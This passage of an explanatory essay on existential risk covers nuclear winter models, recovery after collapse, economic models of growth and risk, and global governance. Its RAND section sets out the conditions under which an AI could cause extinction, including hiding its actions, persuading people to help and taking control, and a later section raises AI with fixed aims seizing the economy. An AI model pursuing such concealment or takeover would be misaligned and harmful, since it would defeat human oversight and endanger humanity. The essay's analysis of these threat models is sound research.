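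Forecasters who expected slow progress have already made some large mistakes, notably about mathematics. GovAI describes further striking advances in mathematics and coding over the past year. These results are good reasons to distrust low forecasts of how well AI will do on tests, but they are weaker evidence about how soon it will replace most human work, which also depends on cost, reliability, law and whether people want it.

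## Could humanity survive and recover from such disasters?

Humanity would probably survive a nuclear war or severe climate change, even if most people died. An engineered pandemic or a hostile AI is harder to rule out as a cause of extinction, and survivors of any disaster might never regain what they had lost. The argument that humanity is robust has four steps:

1. Humans are numerous, live in almost every climate and can change how they live.
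2. A catastrophe would therefore have to reach nearly everyone to end the species.
3. Anyone it missed would have to be unable to find food or have children.
4. If some people did survive, their descendants would have to fail to recover, permanently.

ÓhÉigeartaigh makes the first three points in his review of possible causes of extinction. He adds that people would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time.

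### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear war is a good test of the argument because scientists have modelled its effects from the first fires to the last harvest. The explosions would kill people in and around the targets. People elsewhere would be in danger mainly from nuclear winter, which would develop as follows:

1. Explosions set cities alight, and separate fires merge into firestorms.
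2. Hot air carries soot upwards. Rain soon removes the soot that stays low in the atmosphere.
3. Soot that rises above the weather can stay there for years. It absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it and lifts it higher.
4. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so temperatures and rainfall drop.
5. Crops fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.

In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites their main results, which are over 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion from a war between the United States and Russia. The number depends heavily on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere:

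| War | Explosions | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States–Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Xia and colleagues used the population of 2010, about 6.7 billion, so roughly a billion people would still be alive in the worst case.

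They assumed that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. They also assumed that each country gives as many people as possible just enough to live on, while everyone else gets nothing. Real governments would not ration so efficiently, so this last assumption makes the estimated death toll too low. Assuming that trade stops makes the estimate much higher. In the largest India–Pakistan case, the world would still produce enough for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared food equally between countries. Most of those 2.5 billion deaths would therefore depend on how people responded to the cold. In the worst case, crops would provide about 90% fewer calories, and sharing could not make up the difference.

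The worst case may assume too large a war, since its 4,400 explosions exceed the 4,012 warheads now deployed worldwide. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review required by Congress, a country would more likely use about half its arsenal. The review's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads.

### How high would the soot rise?

Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reached a much less alarming result in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. They simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 small weapons. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the five million in Xia's smallest case. But most of the soot stayed below about 12 kilometres, so rain removed it quickly, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

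When Reisner and colleagues instead started their climate model with five million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, the cooling was similar to earlier findings. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the Los Alamos work with a 2014 study that predicted severe cooling and reaches the same conclusion. The two groups assumed different sources of soot and different kinds of fire.

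One objection to the Los Alamos result is that Reisner and colleagues' fire simulation left out the heat released when water vapour condenses in a rising plume. This heat pushes the plume higher. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps included it in 2022 and found that moderately humid air could carry soot above the weather. They concluded that scientists should not use dry simulations to study how high firestorms lift smoke.

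This is a serious problem for the Los Alamos result, but it matters only if firestorms form. The Hiroshima bomb caused one, but the Nagasaki bomb did not. Modern cities also contain different materials than cities did in 1945, and nobody has good data on how much of that material would burn.

The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and did not decide which side was right. It found that the greatest uncertainties were about the fires and their smoke, and about how ecosystems and societies would react. It recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios and compare their results. Its task excluded radioactive fallout, so the review does not cover everything survivors would face.

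Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that the scientists who expect severe cooling mostly work at universities and civilian agencies, while the sceptics mostly work at weapons laboratories. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a policy that keeps a nuclear first strike credible. In the 1980s the physicist Edward Teller made the opposite accusation, calling Carl Sagan, who had warned of nuclear winter, a "propagandizer". Such motives are a reason to want independent checks, but they are not evidence of how high soot rises. A United Nations panel is expected to report on the question in 2027.

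Billions of lives could depend on which side of the dispute is right, but the answer matters less for the survival of the species. By Xia's estimate, about a billion people would survive even the largest war. Reisner and colleagues modelled only 100 small explosions, so their result is weak evidence about a war between the United States and Russia.

### Food without sunlight

People might also produce food in ways that need little sunlight. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce proposed several in their 2014 book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, such as turning wood into sugar and growing edible bacteria on natural gas. Seaweed grows quickly in dim light, and farmers could move hardy crops such as potatoes towards the equator.

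*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such "resilient foods" for a winter caused by 150 million tonnes of soot. One of the main uncertainties it lists is how much industry, energy and trade would survive. A sugar factory needs electricity, spare parts and paid staff, and might have none of these after a nuclear war. Resilient foods could therefore prevent far more deaths after a volcanic eruption, which would leave most factories standing, than after a war that destroyed them.

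Islands offer another kind of protection. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island countries in 2022 and ranked Australia and New Zealand among the most likely to keep a functioning society through a nuclear winter. Both are far from the likely targets, export a lot of food, and would cool less than the northern continents because the sea around them holds heat.

They would still have serious problems. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* studies which hardy crops New Zealand could grow if all its trade stopped. The country imports its refined fuel, so even with the right seeds, farmers might have no diesel for their tractors. Xia and colleagues also expected refugees to head for both countries.

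Isolation can protect people from disease too. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa kept ships away and had no recorded influenza deaths. In neighbouring Western Samoa, which let an infected ship dock, about a fifth of the population died.

Some researchers have suggested building refuges, such as stocked bunkers with permanent crews. In 2015, Nick Beckstead doubted that these would add much, because submarine crews, remote islanders and isolated peoples already have similar protection. A bunker would help only if a disaster killed all of these people but spared the bunker's crew, and the crew could later survive outside.

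### How many people are enough?

A disaster can kill almost everyone and still leave a large population. The table assumes a starting population of eight billion:

| Share killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

A "minimum viable population" is the smallest population that biologists consider likely to last for a long time. In 2007 Lochran Traill and colleagues reviewed published estimates for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200. The anthropologist Cameron Smith calculated in 2014 that a starship would need at least 14,000 people to keep its population healthy over several generations. Some real groups have started with far fewer people. Genetic studies suggest that the Polynesians who settled New Zealand may have included fewer than 200 women.

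A disaster that killed 99.9% of people would leave 8 million, over 500 times Smith's minimum, but their long-term survival would also depend on whether they could find one another. Suppose they lived in 200,000 separate groups of 40, and 99.9% of the groups then died out. The remaining 200 groups would contain 8,000 people, nearly twice Traill's median. But if the groups never met, each would be a separate population of 40 that could die out after one bad winter or a few generations of inbreeding.

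Survival also depends on what killed everyone else. A sudden pandemic would leave food, tools and farmland behind. If the world had stored enough food to feed 8 billion people for four months, 8 million survivors would in theory have enough for more than 300 years. Most of it would spoil or be too far away, but they would still have time to learn to farm. A famine that killed the same number would leave survivors with empty warehouses and fields that still produced almost nothing. If a disease made nearly everyone infertile, humanity could die out even though billions of people had survived the disease itself.

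### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 researchers at RAND tested the robustness argument against AI. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove it wrong. They did not ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. They examined three methods:

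| Method | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | They found no plausible way | People are too numerous and widely spread |
| Pathogens | They could not rule it out | Reaching communities that isolate themselves |
| Geoengineering | Yes, but the role of AI was unclear | Making vast amounts of gas without anyone noticing |

The team concluded that all the world's nuclear warheads could not produce as much ash as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, or contaminate all farmland. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. However, he thinks it is probably possible to design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected.

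The team used "geoengineering" to mean deliberately heating the planet. They did not think speeding up ordinary climate change could cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than CO2 and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could leave nowhere cool enough to live.

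In every scenario, the AI would need to:

- have extinction as its objective
- control the physical systems that create the threat
- persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed
- keep working after the people who maintained it had died

The last of these is a particular problem for an AI that kills quickly. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND team thought the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. The AI could then hunt for survivors only if robots had already taken over the power stations, mines and chip factories.

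The study cannot prove humanity safe because, as critics pointed out, a very capable AI could use methods that the three researchers had not thought of. But critics could make this objection to any study, however thorough, and it gives no reason to expect that an easier method exists.

Their other main objection is that an AI could take control without killing many people. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the Netherlands' nine million people, and the country surrendered soon afterwards. Once an AI had similar control of the whole world, it could take as long as it liked to kill everyone, or never give control back.

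This shows that RAND's team used a stricter standard than an existential catastrophe requires. It does not refute their findings, because they explicitly chose to study extinction. The comparison with Rotterdam is imperfect, since Germany had an army ready to occupy the country and an AI might not. But Allied armies freed the Netherlands within five years, whereas no outside force could free the whole world.

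### Would civilisation recover?

Historical collapses give some reason for hope. The city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people to a few tens of thousands after the western empire fell, but farming continued and large cities eventually returned to western Europe. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century without ending European civilisation.

But these disasters were regional, and people elsewhere kept their cities, books and trade. After a global collapse, survivors would have no outsiders to learn from. Outsiders can also make things worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. The survivors have descendants today, but colonists took most of the land of indigenous peoples and much of their power to decide their own future.

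Luke Kemp, who has studied the fall of many past states, gives further reasons for caution in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that ordinary people were often better off after past collapses, because they escaped taxes and forced labour and could still feed themselves. Most people today could not feed themselves, since they buy their food and have never farmed. Any fighting would also involve far deadlier weapons.

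In a 2020 analysis, Luisa Rodriguez considered collapses that killed up to 99.99% of people. She thought even very severe ones were unlikely to lead directly to extinction, partly because survivors could live on existing supplies while they learned the skills they needed. They would also have advantages that the first farmers lacked, such as domesticated crops, millions of books, refined metal in every ruined city, and the knowledge that vaccines and electric motors are possible.

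Returning to farming looks easier than returning to industry. People invented agriculture independently in several parts of the world, so it was probably not a lucky accident. The Industrial Revolution began only once, in Britain, and spread before anyone else could have started a separate one, so we cannot tell whether survivors would be likely to industrialize again.

Survivors rebuilding industry would also start with less fuel than the first industrial societies had. People have already used much of the oil and coal that is easiest to reach, and extracting the rest often requires machines that survivors would not have. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that enough coal still remains near the surface to help them, but that we could burn most of it if we carry on for long enough. He sees this as an extra reason to leave coal in the ground. Survivors might manage without coal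 by using water power and charcoal. Brazilian steelmakers still use charcoal, but producing it takes a lot of forest and labour.

Recovery could also take a long time. At 1% growth a year, 8 million people would become 8 billion in about 700 years. At 0.1%, which is closer to the rate for much of history, it would take about 6,900 years. If their risk of extinction were 0.1% a year, they would have a 50% chance of surviving the shorter period and only about a 0.1% chance of surviving the longer one. But that annual risk may be much too high, because our ancestors survived for hundreds of thousands of years in small populations without metal tools or written knowledge.

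In his 2023 work on collapse and existential risk, Haydn Belfield treats recovery as a separate question from survival. Recovery involves more than population and technology. MacAskill thinks the abolition of slavery was not inevitable and depended on particular campaigners and events. If he is right, a second industrial civilisation might keep slavery or never develop democracy. It might also avoid some of our mistakes, and nobody has good evidence about which is more likely. But a violent collapse could easily leave power with whoever had the most weapons.

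### Enemies, repeated shocks and permanent loss of control

The robustness argument is least convincing when something intelligent is trying to make the disaster worse. People can escape soot or a virus by luck or distance, but an intelligent enemy can search for survivors. Suppose it searches for the 200,000 groups in the earlier example and each year destroys a tenth of those that remain. If no new groups form, fewer than one would be left on average after 116 years. The survivors' best hope would be that the enemy stopped looking or broke down, which is why RAND's fourth requirement is so important.

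Several disasters together could also cause human extinction even if none could alone. If two independent disasters each killed 99% of the people still alive, 800,000 would survive both, and a third would leave 8,000. The second would probably be deadlier than the first because it would hit people who were already hungry, sick and short of medicine. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks the most plausible extinctions involving disease may combine it with other causes. According to the RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, a pathogen used in a deliberate attack might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where the survivors lived.

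Finally, a large population and adaptability give no protection against an existential catastrophe that leaves most people alive, such as a permanent tyranny or a gradual loss of influence to AI. Islands and food stores would not help in either case, because everyone on the islands would be affected too.

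## Would slower technological progress make humanity safer?

Slower progress makes humanity safer if the main danger comes from inventing new technologies, or if safety measures take a fixed time to develop no matter how fast technology advances. If the main danger comes from existing technologies that further progress would help control, slower progress makes humanity less safe. Economists have modelled all these cases, but nobody has measured the quantities needed to tell which one we are in.

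### The time spent at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Society passes through every level in turn, so the cumulative risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all the levels:

cumulative risk = ∫ (δ(A) / Ȧ) dA

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. If technology advances twice as fast, society spends half as long at each level and faces half the cumulative risk.

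Suppose that humanity must pass through one level with a hazard of 0.1% a year and another with a hazard of 0.5% before it reaches a level that is completely safe. The table gives its chance of surviving if it spends 100 years at each level, if it spends 50 years at each, and if it stops for ever at the first:

| Chance of surviving | 100 years at each level | 50 years at each level | Stop at the first level |
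|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 74% | 90% |
| 200 years | 55% | 74% | 82% |
| All future time | 55% | 74% | 0% |

Someone who cares whether humanity ever dies out should prefer fast progress, even though it brings the more dangerous level of technology 50 years sooner. Slow progress, or none, is better for someone who cares only about the next century.

Permanent stagnation is the worst choice for long-run survival in this model because the hazard never reaches zero. Aschenbrenner made the same argument in *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, writing that stagnation would leave humanity stuck at a high level of risk. Going backwards would not help either. If a disaster returned the world to 1924 technology, the hazard might be lower for a while, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again.

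If no level of technology is ever safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any constant speed of progress. Faster progress then cannot make catastrophe more likely, but it may make catastrophe happen sooner.

This simple model gives no reason to expect that later levels will be safer. It also assumes that all technologies speed up together, so it does not apply to a policy that speeds up vaccine development and slows research on dangerous pathogens.

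### Why richer societies might buy more safety

To explain why the hazard might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who sets safety policy for the whole world. The planner can lower the hazard by giving up some consumption, for example by banning a profitable but risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The model has two main equations:

C = A·x

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

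The right-hand column gives the values from an example in the December 2024 version of their paper:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Level of technology, expressed as the most that society could consume | 2 at the start |
| g | Growth rate of A | 2% a year |
| x | Share of possible consumption that society keeps, where 1 means no sacrifice for safety | Chosen by the planner |
| C | Actual consumption | A·x |
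| δ | Hazard rate | Depends on A and x |
| δ̄ | A constant that sets the overall size of the hazard | 0.00012 |
| α | Percentage rise in the hazard when A rises by 1% | 1 |
| β | Percentage fall in the hazard when x falls by 1% | 2 |
| ρ | Discount rate, which reduces the weight of future benefits | 2% a year |
| γ | How quickly extra consumption loses its value | 1.5 |

In this model, more advanced technology (a higher A) always raises the hazard if x stays the same. But because β is greater than α, society can use its new wealth to more than offset the added danger. Suppose A doubles and society keeps its consumption unchanged, so x halves. The higher A doubles the hazard and the lower x divides it by four, so the hazard falls by half.

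Whether the planner does this depends on what else the money could buy. When γ is 1.5, people's annual benefit from consumption is 2 − 2/√C, where C is their consumption and C = 1 is a level so low that life is no better than death. Doubling consumption from 2 to 4 adds 0.41 to this benefit, but doubling it from 50 to 100 adds only 0.08. Meanwhile, survival becomes more valuable as consumption grows, because there is a better future to lose.

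The planner compares two quantities. A small percentage increase in consumption brings a benefit in proportion to C^(1−γ), while the extra danger does harm in proportion to β·δ·v, where v is the expected value of humanity's future. At first the benefit is larger even with x at 1, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. As people become richer, the benefit falls and the harm grows. Once they are equal, the planner starts to reduce x, keeping

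C^(1−γ) = β·δ·v

The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country grows richer.

### A ten-year leap forward

In the 2024 example, year 0 stands for 1949 and year 75 for the present. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at about 0.18% around year 100, and then falls, eventually halving about every 170 years. The chance of surviving for ever, starting from today, is about 65%.

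Now suppose that technology suddenly jumps ahead by ten years. Humanity avoids the risk it would have faced in those years, which is the area under the hazard curve:

0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt = 0.05 × (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011

The leap multiplies the chance of long-run survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011, which raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. But people alive at the time would see the annual hazard jump from 0.10% to 0.12% and might well conclude that the leap had been a mistake.

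A longer period of faster growth has a second benefit in the model. A planner who expects a richer future values survival more today, and so has reason to spend more on safety before the new wealth arrives. Making society richer has much the same effect on policy as making the planner more patient.

These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took ρ, γ and g from standard economic estimates, but they chose δ̄, α and β to match the *Stern Review*'s assumed 0.1% and to make the curve easy to see. The peak around year 100 therefore results from the values they chose. A hundred years after the peak, the planner has society forgo about 70% of what it could consume, although it still consumes about twice as much as it did at the peak.

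### Why survival requires γ above 1

Rearranging the planner's rule gives δ = C^(1−γ) / (β·v). When γ is above 1, the yearly benefit from consumption has an upper limit, so v does too, and the hazard falls as consumption rises. With γ at 1.5, for instance, consumption must quadruple to halve the hazard.

When γ is below 1, the yearly benefit of consumption grows without limit. The planner always has a good reason to want more of it, and the hazard never falls to zero. The table changes γ and keeps the other values from the example:

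| γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | 0% |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow | 0% |
| 1.5 | Falls by about 0.4% of its value each year | About 65% |

If γ is 0.5, growth can even shorten humanity's expected lifespan, because the hazard settles at five times today's level.

Most estimates of γ for individuals are above 1, which favours survival. But they are based on how people save and take ordinary risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that people's wish to smooth their own consumption over time may be a poor guide to how much existential risk humanity would accept.

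Growth must also be fast enough. If technology grew in proportion to t^k, where t is time, humanity would survive in the example only if k were greater than 5. Technology that grew as t^4 would improve without limit, but wealth and safety spending would rise too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

### When safety has its own timetable

Faster progress lowers cumulative risk in the planner's world because safety policy keeps up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what happens if it does not. Suppose that safety improves with the calendar, so that the hazard is

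δ = A / (1 + t)²

and that technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k. Time is in arbitrary units, and the only difference between the two cases below is the speed of technology:

| Time | Hazard if k = 0.5 | Cumulative risk | Hazard if k = 1.5 | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.001 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 18 |
| 9,999 | 0.000001 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 198 |
| All future time | Falls to zero | 2 | Falls to zero | No limit |

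Humanity has a 14% chance (e^(−2) ≈ 0.14) of surviving forever with slow technology, but catastrophe is certain with fast technology. The hazard falls towards zero in both cases, but with fast technology it falls too slowly for the total hazard over time to stay finite.

Some safety measures probably take the same amount of time however fast technology advances. A treaty may take ten years to negotiate whether scientists make one dangerous discovery in that time or twenty, and better computers do not make rivals trust each other sooner. Other measures, such as better vaccines and disease surveillance, depend directly on technology or money. Whether faster progress is safer depends largely on which kind of measure we most need.

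### Risk from the act of inventing

The models discussed so far treat existential risk as state risk. In a 2016 paper, the economist Charles Jones modelled transition risk instead, comparing invention to Russian roulette. In his model, faster progress only brings the danger sooner, while stopping early avoids the danger from later inventions.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by making the hazard proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is again the speed of progress. For a fixed safety policy, the effect of going faster depends on ζ:

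- If ζ = 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk.
- If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when they happen together, so faster progress raises the total. This might happen if inspectors are overstretched, or if the lessons of one experiment come too late for the next.
- If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total.

The planner's response can change these results. In the model, once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for the values in the example. This is because one safety measure can cover many experiments. Testing waste water for new diseases, for example, protects against every laboratory in a city. But protective equipment for staff must be bought separately for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their formula overstates how far safety measures can be shared.

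Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2025 revision gives a more qualified conclusion about speed than the 2024 version, which emphasised that acceleration usually lowers risk. They now say that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less cumulative risk, but beyond it society has to choose between the two. According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate may be finite when state risk and transition risk are both present, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

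A simple example shows why. Suppose that crossing a dangerous stretch of technology at today's speed adds 4 percentage points of state risk and 1 point of transition risk. Going twice as fast halves the state risk, and if ζ is 2, it doubles the transition risk:

| Speed compared with today | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Same | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Double | 2 | 2 | 4 |
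| Four times | 1 | 4 | 5 |

In this example, the safest speed is twice today's. If today's speed instead carried 1 point of state risk and 4 of transition risk, the safest speed would be half today's. The revised result is therefore good evidence against permanent stagnation, but it does not show whether progress is now too slow or too fast.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones asked a different question in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which is how much danger people should accept in exchange for the wealth that AI might bring. In one of his examples, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year that society uses it. Society can stop at any time and keep its higher income. The best time to stop depends on γ:

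| γ | Best time to stop | Consumption by then | Risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times higher | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times higher | 4% |

If γ is 2, people soon have little use for more consumption and a great deal to lose. On the same assumptions, even infinite consumption would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, points out an important exception in Jones's paper. People might accept more risk if AI helped them live longer, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

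A high γ therefore favours caution in Jones's model and growth in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. The results differ because Jones assumes that society is safe once it stops using AI, so continuing to use it is a risk, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that society is already in danger and must grow richer to pay for its own safety.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches conclusions closer to Jones's. They compare a world that grows at 1.75% a year without an AI takeover with one in which AI runs the economy and growth approaches the historical pace of improvement in computing, about 20% to 30% a year. When γ is above 1, their planner would pay a large amount to eliminate the risk of extinction, and might refuse to develop such AI if that were impossible. When γ is 1 or less, the gains from growth can outweigh the risk, but the planner would still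 pay a lot to reduce it.

They also describe a way the rise-and-fall curve could fail. An AI system with fixed aims might take control of the economy before anyone realised that growth was creating a new danger. Nobody could then change the policy, so nothing would bring the hazard down as society grew richer.

Delaying AI has a drawback if AI would help with other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that a delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe but leaves humanity exposed for longer to risks such as engineered pathogens. Delay therefore tends to reduce total risk when the risk from AI is high compared with all the others.

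The estimates from Ord and the forecasting tournament allow a rough comparison of the risks and benefits of delaying AI. Ord's estimates for causes other than AI add up to about 9% over a century, or 0.9 percentage points a decade. If safe AI would remove all of these risks, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile only if it cut his 10% risk from AI by more than 0.9 points, or about a tenth. On the superforecasters' much lower figures, the delay would have to remove about a fifth of the AI risk. Neither reduction seems very demanding if people use the ten years to make AI safer. But the estimates are weak, and the other risks may not be spread evenly over the century.

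### Bringing the future forward

Progress might be valuable even if it does not affect the risk of extinction, because people at every later date would be better off. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord argues that this depends on how human history ends. If history were a book in which each chapter is a century and life improves with each chapter, advancing progress would be like skipping a chapter. If humanity will end on a fixed date whatever we do, skipping a chapter makes room for an extra, better one at the end. But if progress itself causes the catastrophe that ends humanity, skipping a chapter also brings the end closer, and humanity loses that chapter without gaining another.

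For transition risk, when ζ is 1, faster progress leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged but makes any catastrophe happen earlier, so people lose years of life they would otherwise have had.

Matt Clancy is more favourable to faster science in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the ordinary benefits of research against the danger that it will make biological catastrophes possible. He suggests that scientists may already have made the discoveries needed for such a catastrophe, so the danger now depends on general technological progress, particularly in AI. If so, slowing science would be too late to help and would still delay new medicines. He also gives evidence that scientists would probably turn to the problem quickly if the danger became obvious.

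Clancy thinks there is about a 50% chance that faster science can reduce existential risk. He recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals, and in most cases ignoring the effect of faster science on catastrophic biological risk. This is sensible for most research, since work on better batteries, for example, has little to do with pandemics. It is less convincing for research on how viruses spread, because the same knowledge creates both the benefits and the danger.

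### Thorstad's objection to the time of perils

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's curve provides one of the few detailed arguments for the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. The hypothesis matters a great deal to people who want to protect the distant future. If the risk were instead one in six every century forever, humanity would survive five more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that average only to six, because the danger would return in the next century.

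If the risk instead fell to zero after this century and humanity then lasted a million years, removing a one in six risk now would add about 170,000 years on average. David Thorstad therefore argues that people who think the present is very dangerous cannot claim an enormous benefit from reducing today's risk unless they have good reason to expect the danger to pass.

According to an online *Summary* of his work, Thorstad considers the rise-and-fall curve the best argument for the time of perils. But he objects that an earlier version of the model (2020) made risk depend on consumption, whereas the most worrying dangers seem to come from technology. A society could consume less and still know how to make a lethal virus.

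Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model avoids this criticism. In that model, the hazard rises with the level of technology even if consumption stays the same, unless society spends more on safety. This answers the objection as Thorstad stated it, but a similar one applies to the assumption that β is greater than α. If α were 3 and β were 2, doubling technology while holding consumption constant would double the hazard, and society could never make itself safe through spending without giving up almost all consumption. Perhaps no amount of money would reliably stop people from misusing a technology that anyone could copy. The model explains how a time of perils could end, but the claim that ours will end depends on values of α and β that nobody has measured.

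### Do governments behave like the planner?

The model's planner acts for the whole world and weighs the costs and benefits of safety correctly, even if it cares little about the distant future. Real governments respond to wealth less reliably. As countries grew richer, many cleaned up the smoke and sulphur in their cities, which benefited their own citizens, but they have been much slower to cut CO2. Reducing existential risk, like cutting CO2, is a global public good, so real spending on it is unlikely to be at the best level, as *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* points out.

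Suppose the planner in the 2024 example were replaced by 20 equal countries, each choosing its own safety spending. Each country would bear the full cost of its spending but receive only a twentieth of the benefit, so it would wait much longer before starting. With the other values unchanged, the hazard would peak roughly a century later than under the planner, at about 1.6% a year instead of 0.18%. The chance of long-run survival would fall from 65% to about 2%.

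A ten-year leap in technology would still reduce risk in this divided world, because richer countries would eventually spend more. But it would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.02 percentage points, while getting the countries to act together would raise it by more than 60. Weak policy therefore does not by itself make slower progress safer. Slower progress helps when policy depends on the date, as in the counterexample, or when racing makes policy worse, for instance because companies skip safety tests to keep up with rivals.

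Current spending gives some idea of how far governments are from the planner's policy. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this probably greatly underestimates the relevant effort, because it leaves out regulatory costs and spending that also prevents smaller disasters. Their planner also spends nothing until the hazard peaks, so low spending today could in principle be the right policy. But they call this feature of the model potentially unappealing, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little even by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

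Decisions about AI may differ even more from the planner's. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide whether to deploy the most powerful systems. They suggest that these people may be unusually willing to take risks, or may feel that competition leaves them no choice. In the model's terms, humanity might then act as if γ were below 1 even if almost everyone's own γ were above 1.

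## Would a global authority remove more danger than it creates?

A global authority, meaning a body or dominant state that can enforce its decisions on every country, would make humanity safer only if it prevented many catastrophes and added very little risk of permanent tyranny. Nobody has measured either effect. The case for such an authority is stronger for dangers that a few governments create, such as arms races, than for dangers that would require it to watch everyone all the time.

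### What policing and global governance would each do

Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need both preventive policing and global governance because they work against different dangers:

| Danger | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals with an easy weapon of mass destruction | Could stop each attacker | Could compel reluctant states to police their territory |
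| States with strong reasons to strike first | Would do little, and might make war worse | Could ban the weapon and inspect every country |
| Many people who each do a little harm | Usually unnecessary, since governments can punish polluters later | Could compel every state to do its part |
| A technology with a danger that nobody has noticed | Would do little | Could stop others from rushing ahead if one country held back |

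Policing might make war worse because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Bostrom compares a country that refused to monitor its citizens to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

The authority he has in mind would need to prevent wars between great powers, control the most dangerous technologies and settle the worst collective action problems, but it could leave most of politics alone. A world government would meet his requirement, but so would a superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency, even if it lacked legitimacy.

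### Why waiting for a warning may be too late

Bostrom doubts that it would work to wait until a specific danger appeared before creating the authority, partly because international agreements take so long. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a danger, and scrapping most of their weapons could have saved them more than $10 trillion, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

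Governments might also have only days or hours to respond if a blogger explained how anyone could use a new laboratory result to cause mass destruction. A worldwide surveillance system would take years to build, but governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom accepts that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", because a future ruler would only have to turn it on.

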